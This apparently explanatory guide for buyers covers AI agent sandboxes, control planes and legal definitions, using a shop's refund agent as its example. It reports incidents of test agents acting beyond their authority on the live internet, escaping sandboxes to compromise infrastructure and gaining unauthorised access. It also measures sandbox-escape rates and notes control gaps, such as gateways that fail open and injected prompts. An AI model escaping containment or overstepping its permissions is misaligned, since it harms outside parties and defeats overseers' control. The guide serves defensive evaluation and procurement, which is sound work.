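Engineers enforce these limits in three main ways, which differ in how much the sandboxed program shares with the host (the computer it runs on). The most important shared part is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every program's requests for files, memory and network connections.

With operating-system restrictions, the program runs directly on the host and the kernel blocks some of its requests. Claude Code does this with Seatbelt, which is built into macOS, or with bubblewrap on Linux. This kind of sandbox starts quickly and suits a programmer who wants the agent to work on files already on the machine. However, the program shares the host's kernel and can use any files and programs the rules don't block, so a forgotten rule leaves a file or program exposed.

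A container gives a program its own view of the files, processes and network, as if it had a computer to itself. The program normally still uses the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can let the program escape. On Linux, containers and operating-system restrictions overlap, because bubblewrap creates its private view with the same kernel features that containers use. Some containers add a layer such as gVisor, which Anthropic uses for claude.ai. gVisor handles many of the program's requests itself, so fewer reach the host's kernel.

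A virtual machine imitates a whole computer. The one Cowork uses has its own Linux kernel, file system and list of processes. A program called a hypervisor separates it from the host. If an attacker gains full administrator rights inside the virtual machine, the hypervisor's limits still apply.

| Method | What the program has to itself | What it still shares with the host |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system restrictions | Very little | The kernel, and any files and programs the rules don't block |
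| Container | Its own view of files, processes and network | The kernel, and any folders or connections the owner adds |
| Virtual machine | A kernel, file system and processes | The hardware, the hypervisor, and any folders or connections the owner adds |

A virtual machine is generally the strongest of the three, but using one does not by itself make a product safe. If the shop attaches its whole customer archive to a virtual machine, the agent can damage the archive without getting past the hypervisor. Anthropic reports that gVisor and the hypervisors have been dependable across its products, but that its own allowlist software failed in its most consequential case. A buyer who is offered a virtual machine should therefore ask who wrote the software that controls its connections, and who has tested it.

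Strong isolation also limits what defenders can monitor. Many companies install security software that monitors every program on an employee's computer, but that software cannot monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, which Anthropic concedes is not the same as live monitoring.

### What is inside the boundary in four products

Anthropic's three products and OpenAI's programmatic tool calling all isolate code, but they put different things outside the boundary.

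| Product | Where the code runs | Network access | What stays outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai code execution | A gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, with files that last for one session | Anthropic's post gives no default | Connectors to other services |
| Claude Code | The user's computer, under operating-system restrictions | Blocked by default | The process that decides whether to sandbox each command |
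| Claude Cowork | A virtual machine on the user's computer | Only destinations on an allowlist | The agent loop, local MCP servers and the user's credentials |
| OpenAI's programmatic tool calling | An isolated environment that OpenAI runs | No direct access | The developer's own tools, such as `issue_refund` |

The claude.ai container mainly protects Anthropic and its other customers, because the code never runs on the user's machine. Claude Code and Cowork have to protect the user's files. A supplier that promises "full isolation" should specify who is protected from whom.

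Claude Code's sandbox allows some commands to run unrestricted by design. A process outside the sandbox decides whether to enforce the restrictions for each command, and Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can get a command to run without them. The sandbox still helps a lot in practice, because users had been approving about 93% of permission requests and it reduced the number of requests by 84%, leaving fewer for people to approve without careful checking.

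A buyer can also ask what runs before a product's sandbox starts, since the sandbox can't contain code that has already run. Researchers reported three flaws in Claude Code that let a downloaded project run code before the user had agreed to trust its folder. Anthropic now waits for the user to agree before reading a project's settings.

A description of an agent's sandbox can go out of date, as happened with Cowork. At first the entire agent loop ran inside the virtual machine, and no component outside had the authority to grant an exception. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working. Anthropic moved the loop outside, where the agent can help the user fix the fault, and left code execution inside. The company considers the effect on security minimal, since the virtual machine still controls which files and connections that code can use. This is reasonable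 for scripts, but "Cowork runs in a virtual machine" now describes only part of the agent.

Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of Cowork's virtual machine, partly because some of them need to work with databases and other programs on the host. It treats them like any other software a user installs. An agent can therefore run its scripts inside a virtual machine but call a tool that runs on the host without the virtual machine's limits.

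In its research, OpenAI uses "sandboxes" to mean isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out a model's actions, such as editing a presentation. It turns off internet access for some tasks, which implies that these sandboxes may be online for others. NHIMG, an industry group for software identities, uses a wider definition, in which the sandbox allows tool use and carries the agent's access, state and audit trail. A supplier that says its agent is sandboxed could therefore mean the whole controlled system around the agent, as in NHIMG's definition, or only the place where scripts run, as in Anthropic's current practice for Cowork.

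### Test environments and regulatory sandboxes

Software developers also call a test environment a sandbox. *What is Sandbox?*, a glossary entry from the training company Training Camp, first defines a sandbox as a copy of the live system in which tests don't affect the live components or data. It then gives the security meaning as if the two were the same.

An agent can have a test environment without a security sandbox, or a security sandbox without a test environment. Payment providers commonly offer a test environment, also called a sandbox, that uses pretend money. If the support agent is connected to one, `issue_refund` can return "accepted" and the owner of the cracked kettle will receive nothing. That is useful before launch, but it doesn't show what the agent's scripts can reach. A test environment may have no security limits, and if somebody has copied real customers' addresses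 into the test data and connected a real mail system, the agent can email those customers.

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tries out a new product under a regulator's supervision, for a limited time and under agreed conditions, sometimes with relief from particular rules. The EU's AI Act provides for such sandboxes, which can include testing in real-world conditions. The shop's agent could take part in one while paying real refunds to customers from a server with no technical isolation.

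If a supplier says its agent "was developed in a sandbox", the shop can ask whether the sandbox limits what the program can do, replaces real data with test data, or gives the supplier legal permission for a trial, because the phrase could mean any of these.

### Escapes, permitted access and misconfiguration

A sandbox escape occurs when a program gets past the technical boundary of its sandbox. In 2026 several organisations reported that agents under test had acted against outside systems. In some of these cases no boundary failed, so they were not sandbox escapes.

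The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, describes in its *Incident Report* how it gave seven models a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks, in 122 runs. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI's investigation identified no resulting real-world harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, but it ran them in virtual machines to keep them away from its other systems. It found that no agent tried to break out of the virtual machines.

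The sandbox protected AISI, as it was designed to, but not people on the internet, because the agents could reach the internet. In the terms used for the support agent, the actions were inside the agents' action space but outside their authority. AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access, and it is adding finer network controls and live monitoring.

Some of the figures count actions and others count runs. Of the 19 actions, 17 came from Anthropic's model Mythos 5 and two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI says these were not 19 separate incidents, because most were part of one agent's sustained activity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the count for Mythos 5 alone as 9 of 43 runs. That is 21%, compared with 8% for all the models together. Both percentages describe the same incident, and neither is an escape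 rate.

Isolation failed in OpenAI's July incident. During internal cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI's models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's technical report describes the agents as moving "beyond their sandbox environment". "Escape" is the right word here, and an incident report should also name the boundary that failed and the systems the agents reached.

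A sandbox can also be misconfigured. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error had connected them to the open internet. This access was unintended, unlike the access AISI provided, and Claude did not have to defeat a control to get online, whereas OpenAI's models did. Calling this an "escape" would lead investigators to look for a flaw in the isolation software, when they need to find out who set up the connection and why nobody checked it.

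Even a sandbox escape can be minor. Anthropic reports that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a sandbox vulnerability to read files outside its environment, and rates the incident as low severity. A contract that requires a supplier to report "any sandbox escape" would cover this incident and OpenAI's, but not AISI's 19 actions. If the shop wants to hear about all of them, it should require reports of any action outside the agent's authority, whether or not a boundary failed.

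### What 3.1% counts

In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, a model for approved cybersecurity and biomedical organisations. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that, in deliberately weakened sandboxes, the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of test scenarios. The figure was 3.3% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. Kovacs (2026) reported the result under a headline that is easy to misread, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*.

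Mythos 5.2 used something from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of test scenarios, or about 31 in every 1,000. The testers had weakened the sandboxes on purpose, so the figure doesn't show how often the model can break out of a properly built sandbox, or how often it leaves its sandbox during ordinary tasks such as handling a shop's support cases.

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes in detail an Anthropic test of whether models escape their sandboxes. Siren gives a model a routine task in a weakened sandbox and places something outside the sandbox that would help the model finish. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site DoNews, reports that the test has 26 flawed sandboxes, including containers and virtual machines, and more than 1,700 scenarios. The task may sound urgent, but it neither tells nor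 permits the model to leave the sandbox. A second, hardened sandbox surrounds the weak one so that the test cannot affect real systems.

Siren separates three kinds of behaviour:

| What the model does | Result for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models |
|---|---|
| Reaches outside the sandbox, or tries to | 21% to 32% of scenarios |
| Uses what it finds there | No figure in the DoNews article |
| Uses it without reasonable justification | 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios |

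The 3.1% figure falls between the two ranges and is described in almost the same words as the middle row, so it probably counts that behaviour, though the two sets of results may come from different versions of the test. A supplier could report that the same model leaves its sandbox in about a quarter of cases, in 3% or in 1%, depending on which behaviour it called an "escape". A buyer comparing two models should check that both figures count the same behaviour.

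These figures measure what a model tends to do when a way out exists, not whether it can find a way out of a sound sandbox. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* introduces SandboxEscapeBench, which measures agents' ability to break out of containers. A model could be very capable of escaping and rarely do it, or try often and fail.

In Siren's tests, models reached outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often when the testers described the sandbox, said what was off limits, and told them to stop and report if they lacked access. The shop could easily add similar instructions, but they are text in the model's context, like a $100 limit that exists only in the prompt. Anthropic cautions that they don't replace configuring the sandbox correctly and fixing its flaws.

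### A checklist for the support agent

Suppose the shop has given its support agent a code tool for jobs such as the kettle recall, and the supplier says the agent "runs in a sandbox". The answers below describe one plausible setup.

| Question | Answer for the support agent |
|---|---|
| Which meaning of "sandbox" does the supplier intend? | Technical limits on a live system, with real customers and real money |
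| Which parts of the agent are inside? | Only the scripts that the model writes |
| What separates them from the host? | A container that shares the host's kernel |
| Which files can they read, and which can they change? | They can read the recall list and write to one temporary folder |
| Where can they connect, and what can they do there? | Nowhere |
| Which credentials are inside? | None, because the harness holds the payment credential |
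| What limits their running time and cost? | The container stops a script after 60 seconds |
| Who or what can make an exception? | Two named engineers, but not the harness or the model |
| What could the agent learn from the data inside? | The names and order numbers of 20 customers |
| Who can see what happens inside? | Staff can read the logs afterwards, but nobody watches live |
| Which side effects can the agent cause from outside the sandbox? | Refunds of up to $100 per call, and emails to any address |

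These are good answers for a script. If the model writes a script that tries to copy the customer database or send it to a stranger, it will fail because it can't reach the database or the internet. The sandbox doesn't improve the answer in the last row. When the model requests `issue_refund`, the harness contacts the payment provider from outside the container, and the provider sends real money. A fraudster who deceives the model with a false complaint therefore doesn't need access to the container. The protections against this fraud are in the harness and at the payment provider.

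Even the answers about the script depend on how the shop uses it. To send the recall's 20 refund instructions from inside the container, the script would need a network connection and a payment credential there, which together are enough to pay the wrong people. Programmatic tool calling avoids this because the harness makes each payment.

The question about data is easy to overlook when the agent has no internet connection. AISI ran OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, on its research platform with no external network access except a link to language models, and told it to find out all it could about its deployment. The agent identified AISI by name, inferred the operator's full name, and worked out part of the organisation's cloud infrastructure and a timeline of its research. Anything a sandboxed agent learns this way can later appear in an output that is allowed to leave the sandbox, such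 as an email from the support agent to a customer.

An engineer can check several of the answers directly by running a harmless script inside the container. The script should try to open a marker file in a forbidden folder, connect to a test address that the shop owns, and run for longer than 60 seconds. All three attempts should fail, and the logs should record them. The shop should repeat the test after every update, because a supplier can move a component across the sandbox boundary without changing the product's name, as Anthropic did with Cowork.

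The supplier could then replace its sentence with two: "Scripts written by the model run in a container with no network access or credentials. The harness runs outside the container and can refund up to $100 per call on any order."

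## How to find out what an agent control plane controls

The supplier might also tell the shop that the support agent "runs under an agent control plane". This is the part of a system that registers, configures, permits, monitors or stops agents, and products differ in which of these they do. The shop could be getting a catalogue of its agents, a set of dashboards, or software that can refuse a refund. Only the last would stop a wrong payment from leaving the shop's account.

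### Where the term comes from

The term "control plane" comes from computer networking. *Software-Defined Networking (SDN)* (Haleplidis, Pentikousis and colleagues, 2015) defines it as the functions that decide how network devices should forward packets, the small units in which data travels. The control plane sends these decisions to the devices, and the data plane forwards, drops or changes each packet accordingly. A separate management plane handles monitoring, configuration and maintenance. By that standard, a product that only lists agents and charts their activity is a management plane, even if it is called a control plane.

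In Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs on groups of computers, the control plane makes decisions for the whole group, such as which computer should run a program. According to Kubernetes' *Cluster Architecture*, it also reacts to events, for example by starting another copy of a program when too few are running. Cloud companies also divide single services into a control plane and a data plane. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, publishes a separate programming kit for each part of its Agent Registry. In cloud services generally, the control plane is where a customer sets a service up, so the phrase in a technical manual may have nothing to do with governing agents.

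The comparison with networks fails because an agent, unlike a packet, chooses its next step. IBM's *What is an agent control plane?* places each agent in the data plane, where it runs tasks and uses tools. The support agent's model also chooses there whether to request a refund, ask for a photograph or refuse. The control plane can limit those choices in advance, but it can't specify every step. To enforce the limits, the shop needs something that checks each request against them while the agent is running.

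Two recent designs handle this differently. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) keeps the networking division as far as possible. Its control plane defines the rules and sends them to a gateway, which intercepts each request before the action happens. Some rules are fixed, such as which tools an agent may call. Others depend on the user's intent or on earlier steps, so an engine gathers that context before deciding. *Brain API* (2026) moves planning into the control plane, which interprets the request, applies the policies and produces an execution plan for the data plane to carry out. This design fits the comparison with networks better, but its control plane includes much of what the shop would call its agent.

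### What vendors and analysts mean by it

IBM gives one of the broadest definitions of a control plane, as the system that "deploys, operates, monitors and governs AI agents across an organization". In IBM's description, the control plane also routes requests to the right agent, manages agents' memory and retries failed tool calls. A harness does some of these jobs too, so two engineers could divide them differently between the harness and the control plane. IBM advises organisations to specify what belongs in each.

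The analyst firm Forrester evaluates technology products for business buyers. Its *Announcing Our Evaluation Of The Agent Control Plane Market* (December 2025) divides agent technology into three planes: one for building agents, one for orchestrating them inside business processes, and the control plane, for overseeing them across vendors. But it also says that a control plane "inventories, governs, orchestrates, and assures" agents, so orchestration falls under two of the three planes. A company that sells an orchestrator could claim either label.

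Forrester wants oversight to be "out-of-band", outside the agent's execution loop, so that it still works when an agent or the software running it misbehaves. One of its examples is Airbnb's system for testing changes to its service, where independent guardrails halt an experiment if the measurements drift too far. This is a good reason to keep the rules and the off switch away from the agent. But stopping a particular refund still requires a component in the agent's path, between the model and the payment provider.

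A narrower definition centers on that component. NHIMG's *Agent Control Plane* describes "the policy layer that decides what an AI agent may do before execution", and warns against treating an inventory entry as control. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) assigns a similar role to what it calls a reasoning plane. This plane evaluates each proposed action based on whom the agent acts for, its current plan, the state of the session and earlier decisions. The paper argues that a database has access to the agent's request for a record but not to the rule about who may use that record.

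Kandasamy (2025), in *Control Plane as a Tool*, uses the term for an interface that the agent itself calls. Instead of four tools, the support agent would have one. The model would send it a request such as "refund order 4471", and the control plane would then:

1. read the descriptions of the available tools and pick out candidates;
2. apply its routing rules, which can include policy filters and user preferences;
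3. call the chosen tool and log the interaction;
4. return the result to the agent.

With this design, the shop can add or replace tools without changing the agent. But software behind the interface now selects `issue_refund` instead of the agent's model, so a log of the model's requests would no longer show which tool ran. In Kandasamy's design, this software can also be an agent. The paper proposes the design and leaves testing its safety and performance to later work.

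The three largest cloud companies use the term differently. Microsoft (2025) introduced its Agent 365 product as "the control plane for AI agents", with five capabilities: registry, access control, visualisation, interoperability and security. When the product became generally available in May, Microsoft (2026) said it was meant to "observe, govern, and secure" agents. Other Microsoft products handle much of this work. Microsoft's *Stay in control as agents become part of everyday work* assigns threats to Defender, identities and access to Entra, and data to Purview. A buyer should therefore ask which of these products the quoted price includes.

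Google splits the work by function. Google Cloud's *Govern your agents* lists agent identity, a registry, policies, a gateway that enforces the policies, and observability. In networking terms, the gateway belongs to the data plane, and Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway ISV partners* calls it a "programmable data plane". Google Cloud's *Networking patterns for self hosted agents* describes the same division, in which one service distributes policies and a proxy (a program that relays traffic) applies them. But *Securing the agentic era*, a post on Google Cloud's security community site, calls the gateway "a centralized control plane", so Google's descriptions of it conflict.

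AWS documents its registry and its access checks separately. The registry, which AWS (2026) made generally available on 31 August, is a searchable catalogue of agents, tools and MCP servers. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a different feature, which checks requests that pass through an AWS gateway before allowing access to a tool.

All these companies have something to sell. IBM markets a control plane within watsonx Orchestrate, and its definition covers orchestration. Forrester sells research on the market it is defining. A vendor has little reason to choose a definition that excludes its own product, though the definitions can still be useful.

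### Eight functions behind one name

A buyer can avoid the argument over definitions by asking about functions. The right-hand column shows what each would do for the support agent.

| Function | What it does | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Registry | Lists agents and tools | Records `support-agent`, its owner and its four tools |
| Identity | Establishes which agent is making a request | Shows that a refund request came from `support-agent` |
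| Configuration | Sets an agent's model, tools and limits | Leaves out a tool for changing bank details |
| Policy decision | Determines whether a request meets the rules | Returns "deny" for a refund above the limit |
| Policy enforcement | Lets the request through or stops it | Keeps the request from reaching the payment provider |
| Monitoring | Records and reports what agents do | Alerts staff when refunds suddenly double |
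| Approval | Holds a request until someone decides | Shows a large refund to staff |
| Shutdown | Stops an agent and withdraws its access | Ends all refunds during a fraud |

Policy decision and policy enforcement are the easiest to confuse, because vendors often sell them together. A service's "deny" decision has no effect unless another component enforces it. The word "approval" is ambiguous too. In AWS's registry, a curator approves or rejects catalogue records. If a supplier says "every agent goes through approval", staff may have approved the support agent's catalogue entry without reviewing any of the refunds it issues.

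Three kinds of product each cover part of the table. A gateway sits between agents and whatever they call, so it can stop a request, but it can't detect traffic that bypasses it. An orchestrator chooses which agent or program runs next. It might send a complaint to the refund agent and then the fraud agent without checking whether either is allowed to pay. An observability tool collects logs, measurements and traces, but doesn't stop anything by itself.

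Vendors of all three now compete for the same label. *Lack of AI Agent Oversight Brings Dueling Approaches* (Dunlap, 2026) describes a continuing dispute over whether companies should co-ordinate their agents through a control plane or an orchestration framework. A later Forrester survey of the market profiles 33 vendors. WSO2, one of the 33, says they include cloud companies, observability platforms, API providers and makers of agent frameworks.

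The next table compares four vendors' products. The IBM column draws on IBM's *Agentic Control Plane*, which describes what watsonx Orchestrate offers. "Ask" marks a point to check with the vendor, as the product may have the function.

| Function | Microsoft Agent 365 and related products | Google's Agent Platform | AWS Agent Registry and AgentCore | IBM watsonx Orchestrate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
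| Registry | Yes, including some agents on other clouds | Yes | Yes | Ask |
| Identity | Through Entra | An ID for each agent | Rules can use the identity of the user behind a request | Yes |
| Configuration | Helps deploy and organise agents | Access rules, content filters and token budgets | Policies and registry records | Tests agents before publication and helps tune them |
| Policy decision | Defender, for Copilot Studio agents | Google's policy services or an outside engine | A policy engine | Central policies |
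| Policy enforcement | Copilot Studio stops the call | Agent Gateway | AgentCore Gateway | Yes, but ask where |
| Monitoring | Dashboards and alerts | Records of traffic through the gateway | Logs, measurements and traces | Audit logs, traces and costs |
| Approval of an action | Ask | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| Shutdown | Promised for agents on AWS and Google Cloud | Ask | Ask | Ask |

The entry on Microsoft's enforcement applies to agents made with Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents. Copilot Studio contacts Defender before each tool call, and Defender decides whether to allow it (Microsoft, 2026). This does not mean that Agent 365 can block a refund by an agent running on another company's cloud. In May, Microsoft previewed a connection that copies lists of agents from AWS and Google Cloud into its own registry, and said customers would "soon" be able to start, stop and delete those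 agents.

### A $140 refund, blocked or only recorded

Suppose a coffee machine arrives broken, and the model requests a refund of its full price, $140. The shop has moved its $100 refund limit from the harness to a gateway like AWS's, which has two rules. One permits `support-agent` to use `issue_refund`, and the other forbids any amount above $100. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains that a rule that forbids a request overrides any rule that permits it.

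| Step | Plane that blocks | Plane that only records |
|---|---|---|
| Model's output | Requests a $140 refund | Requests a $140 refund |
| Policy decision | Deny | Deny |
| What the gateway does | Refuses the request | Passes it to the payment provider |
| What the harness receives | An error | "Accepted" |
| What the customer receives | Nothing yet | $140 |
| What the model might do next | Pass the case to staff | Email the customer to confirm the refund |

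The policy decision is "deny" in both columns. If the shop's monthly report counts denials as "refunds prevented", it will include a refund that the customer received. A useful log keeps the decision, the enforcement and the provider's reply in separate fields.

One product can have both modes. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes two switches, one for the whole policy engine and one for each rule. If the engine is set to record only, even a rule marked "active" can't stop a request, so a screenshot of an active $100 limit doesn't prove that the limit is enforced. Classmethod's *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy* tested the engine's recording mode and found that the gateway's ordinary log messages looked the same whether the policy allowed or denied the call. An investigator may have to look in the traces instead.

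Setting a single rule to "record only" can let requests through or block them, depending on the rule. If the shop sets only the $100 rule to record, the $140 refund goes through, and AWS counts it as a decision the rule would have changed. But if the shop sets the rule that permits refunds to record, the gateway will refuse even the $64 kettle refund, because AWS denies anything that no active rule permits.

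Recording is a sensible way to try out a rule. If 30 of last week's 400 refund requests exceeded $100, staff can look at those 30 before the rule starts blocking refunds. Google offers a similar trial mode and a report of what its rules "would have blocked". If no requests matched, the rule would not have disrupted last week's traffic, but it may be that nobody tried anything the rule should catch.

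Blocking should be tested too, especially at the limit. AWS describes its example refund rule as allowing "$500 or less", but the code allows only amounts below $500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500. AWS also evaluates each rule using only the current request, so the shop would still need its separate limit on each order.

The shop's policy is that staff decide on refunds above $100, but refusing the agent's request doesn't send the case to them. The gateway in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* can allow, deny or modify a request, or escalate it to a person. Escalation suits the $140 refund best. Modifying it to $100 would satisfy the limit but leave the customer $40 short. According to Microsoft, when an outside security service blocks a tool call in Copilot Studio, the agent stops and tells the user that their message is blocked. That may be right for an attack,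 but it is a poor response to a customer asking for a refund on a broken coffee machine.

The outside service may also have fewer usable options than its menus show. Pangea's *Copilot Studio* explains that Copilot Studio accepts only "allow" or "block" for a whole tool call. If a customer configures Pangea's service to edit a request, for instance by removing a card number, the service reports the problem but allows the request unchanged.

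### Agents and calls that bypass the plane

A control plane controls only what passes through it. In Kubernetes, the program that manages containers on each computer manages only those that Kubernetes created. Similarly, AWS's policies apply to traffic through its gateways. If the support agent's harness also has the payment provider's key, a developer can send refund requests straight to the provider, and the gateway's $100 limit won't apply. Keeping the key where only the gateway can use it prevents this.

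Having a gateway is not enough either. Trend Micro's *Configure policy engine for AgentCore gateway* warns that without a policy engine, an agent that has logged in to an AWS gateway can call any tool behind it. So a supplier could truthfully say that all calls "go through the gateway" even if the gateway checks almost nothing.

Google's defaults are stricter, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview*. The gateway blocks access to unregistered tools unless the customer changes this. Google's own agent-hosting services send their traffic through the gateway automatically, but the documentation also recommends a separate rule to restrict agents to approved gateways. The gateway can carry any web traffic, but its built-in rules can identify a particular tool only when the request uses MCP. If `issue_refund` uses an ordinary web interface instead, the shop may need a custom check to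 tell a refund from an order search.

Other gaps depend on the type of agent. Copilot Studio skips the outside security check for what Microsoft calls "classic" agents, which don't use its newer AI-based orchestration. An employee might install an agent on a laptop without telling anyone. Microsoft has previewed a page that finds such agents on Windows devices and lets administrators apply controls. OpenClaw is among the first agents it supports. A customer's gateway can't check a web search that the model's vendor runs on its own servers.

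Some calls reach the control plane without revealing most of their effects. In the kettle recall, for example, a gateway would detect the script's 20 refunds only if the script's own traffic also had to pass through it. *ActPlane* (2026) proposes enforcing rules in the operating system as well.

The shop can look for bypasses without understanding the whole architecture. It can ask the payment provider for last month's refunds and match each one to an entry in the gateway's log. Any refund without a matching entry bypassed the gateway.

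### When the plane is slow or unavailable

A control plane that checks every call can also fail during a call. The action then either goes ahead unchecked, which is called failing open, or stops, which is called failing closed.

Copilot Studio's outside check fails open by default. The security service has one second to reply, and Microsoft says that if no answer arrives in time, "the agent assumes approval". An administrator can choose to block the call instead. Microsoft says that Defender, which it lists among the services that can do this checking, inspects every tool call before execution, but by default a call proceeds if the check takes too long. If the support agent makes 300 refunds an hour and 2% of the checks are late, six refunds an hour go out unchecked.

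Google Cloud's *Delegate authorization with Service Extensions* also uses a one-second limit in its sample settings, with `failOpen: false`, so a late answer stops the request. Another version of the guide has `failOpen: true` in its sample for the same checking service. Engineers who copy different versions could build gateways that behave in opposite ways during an outage.

The failure setting can differ between tools. The shop might let `find_order` continue during an outage but stop `issue_refund`, since a customer can wait for a refund more easily than the shop can recover one.

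### Questions for the supplier

The differences between these products suggest the following questions:

- Which of the eight functions does the product perform, and which need another licence or product?
- Which agents and tool calls bypass it, including scripts, vendor-run tools and agents on laptops?
- What can it check about a call: only the tool's name, or also the amount and the order?
- Does each rule block requests or only record them, and who can change that?
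- What happens if no answer arrives in time, and can the shop set this separately for each tool?
- When it refuses a request, who hears about it, and can staff still approve the request?
- When someone shuts an agent down, do its credentials stop working too, and what happens to payments already under way?
- What customer data does it receive, and where does that data go?

The last question matters because good checks need context. Copilot Studio sends an outside service the user's latest message, recent chat history, the results of earlier tool calls and the arguments for the proposed call. Microsoft warns that the service's provider may process and store this data outside the organization's region. For the support agent, the data could include customers' complaints and addresses.

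The shop should ask the supplier for a demonstration with the payment provider's test account. The supplier can submit refunds of $100 and $140, submit another from an unregistered agent, and then turn off the policy service and try again. The payment provider's records, rather than the control plane's dashboards, will show which requests got through.

### The missing standards

The shop might one day want one control plane for agents from several vendors. Forrester's *Agent Control Planes Still Need A Robust Standards Stack* (2026) argues that three kinds of standard are missing. The first is a stable format for recording what agents do. OpenTelemetry's unfinished conventions cover model and tool calls, but not which business policy applied to an agent.

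The second is a portable description of an agent's identity, covering its model, tools, permissions and spending limits. Forrester considers this the most important gap. MCP connects agents to tools and other protocols describe what agents can do, but none was designed to carry this whole description from development into operation. Google's agent IDs use the identity standard SPIFFE, but they wouldn't give another vendor's plane the shop's $100 limit on the agent.

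The third is a common format for instructions between planes. Suppose the shop uses one vendor's console to withdraw the support agent's permission to issue refunds, but the agent runs on another vendor's cloud. The first system has to send the change in a form the second can read and apply. Without a standard, someone has to build that connection for each pair of products or make the change in both systems.

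Forrester polled 47 technology vendors in February. Of these, 79% saw agent control planes as a distinct product category and 92% had assigned a product manager or team to the area, but only 40% reported customers asking for one in tenders or purchases. Even by their own account of their market, vendors seem to have been ahead of their customers. Forrester also argues, unconvincingly, that the gaps "validate the architecture" by showing where standards are needed. The same gaps would exist if dividing the work into three planes were impractical.

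There has been some progress since March, mostly in finding agents and in shared software. In *Salesforce Stakes Out Multi-Vendor Agent Control Plane*, Ashley (2026) judged in April that Salesforce's claim to cover several vendors held for discovering agents but was still unproven for enforcement. Microsoft's connections to AWS and Google Cloud followed in May and also began with discovery. By 31 August, AWS's registry could automatically detect agents across an organisation, but only those using AWS's own agent-hosting service and gateways. Agentgateway, an open-source gateway that can apply one policy across model providers, now belongs to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation, according to *From sovereign models to sovereign agents*, a post by the software company Solo.io. Companies that use Agentgateway share an enforcement program, which is useful but is not a standard that competing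 products can follow.

NIST's project on agent identity has not yet produced a standard either. So a supplier that offers one control plane for every vendor's agents should be able to show the shop how it withdraws the refund permission from an agent on someone else's cloud, and how many seconds later that agent's refunds start to fail.

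## Which official definitions apply

In most places, it makes no legal difference whether the shop's support agent counts as an "agent". *Mind the Gap*, a survey from March 2026, found no widely accepted binding definition of agentic AI in legislation or the main treaties. Laws on AI, personal data and consumer rights still apply to the support agent, under broader terms such as "AI system". Most official documents that define agents are standards or guidance, and their definitions bind the shop only if a contract or a law adopts them.

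A statute binds everyone within its scope, and courts can enforce it. In the US, a regulation is a rule that an agency makes under a statute, while an EU regulation is itself a law that applies directly in every member state. An executive order directs the president's departments and agencies and cannot override a statute. Technical standards are voluntary by default. Guidance sets out what an official body recommends. A regulator might ask after an incident why a company ignored it, but usually could not fine the company for that alone. A working paper contributes to a debate.

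| Document | Kind | Whom it binds | What it defines |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | EU regulation, with the force of a statute | Organisations that supply or use AI systems in the EU | "AI system" and "AI regulatory sandbox", but not "agent" |
| Title 15, section 9401(3) of the US Code | Statute | Federal bodies under that chapter, and anyone under a law that borrows the definition | "Artificial intelligence" |
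| Executive Order 14434 | Executive order | US federal departments and agencies | "Super Intelligence" |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | International standard | Parties that adopt it | "AI agent" |
| NIST's security overlays for agents | Planned guidelines | Nobody yet | Nothing yet |
| The six security agencies' guidance | Guidance | Nobody | "Agentic AI systems" |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Voluntary framework | Nobody | "Agentic AI", with some common features of agents |
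| The OECD's paper on agentic AI | Working paper | Nobody | AI agents and agentic AI |

A drafter will find better definitions of "tool call" and "agent control plane" in technical sources, such as the MCP standard and the vendor's own documentation. The EU AI Act defines "sandbox" only in the regulatory sense, as a supervised trial of a new product, so a contract that requires "a sandbox as defined in the EU AI Act" would not require any technical isolation.

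### How the EU AI Act covers agents

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. The support agent and the delivery chatbot clearly qualify. The program that sorts the shop's emails very probably does too, because its model infers a label from each message. Whether engineers would call that program an agent makes no difference under the Act. The thermostat does not qualify because it follows a fixed rule and infers nothing.

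The shop's duties under the Act depend largely on what it uses the system for. If it used the same model and harness to filter job applications, the system would be in the Act's high-risk category, with much heavier duties once those take effect. The main duty for a refund system is lighter and falls on the provider, who has to design it so that people dealing with it directly know it is AI, unless this is obvious. The owner of the cracked kettle should therefore be able to tell that an AI system is answering her emails.

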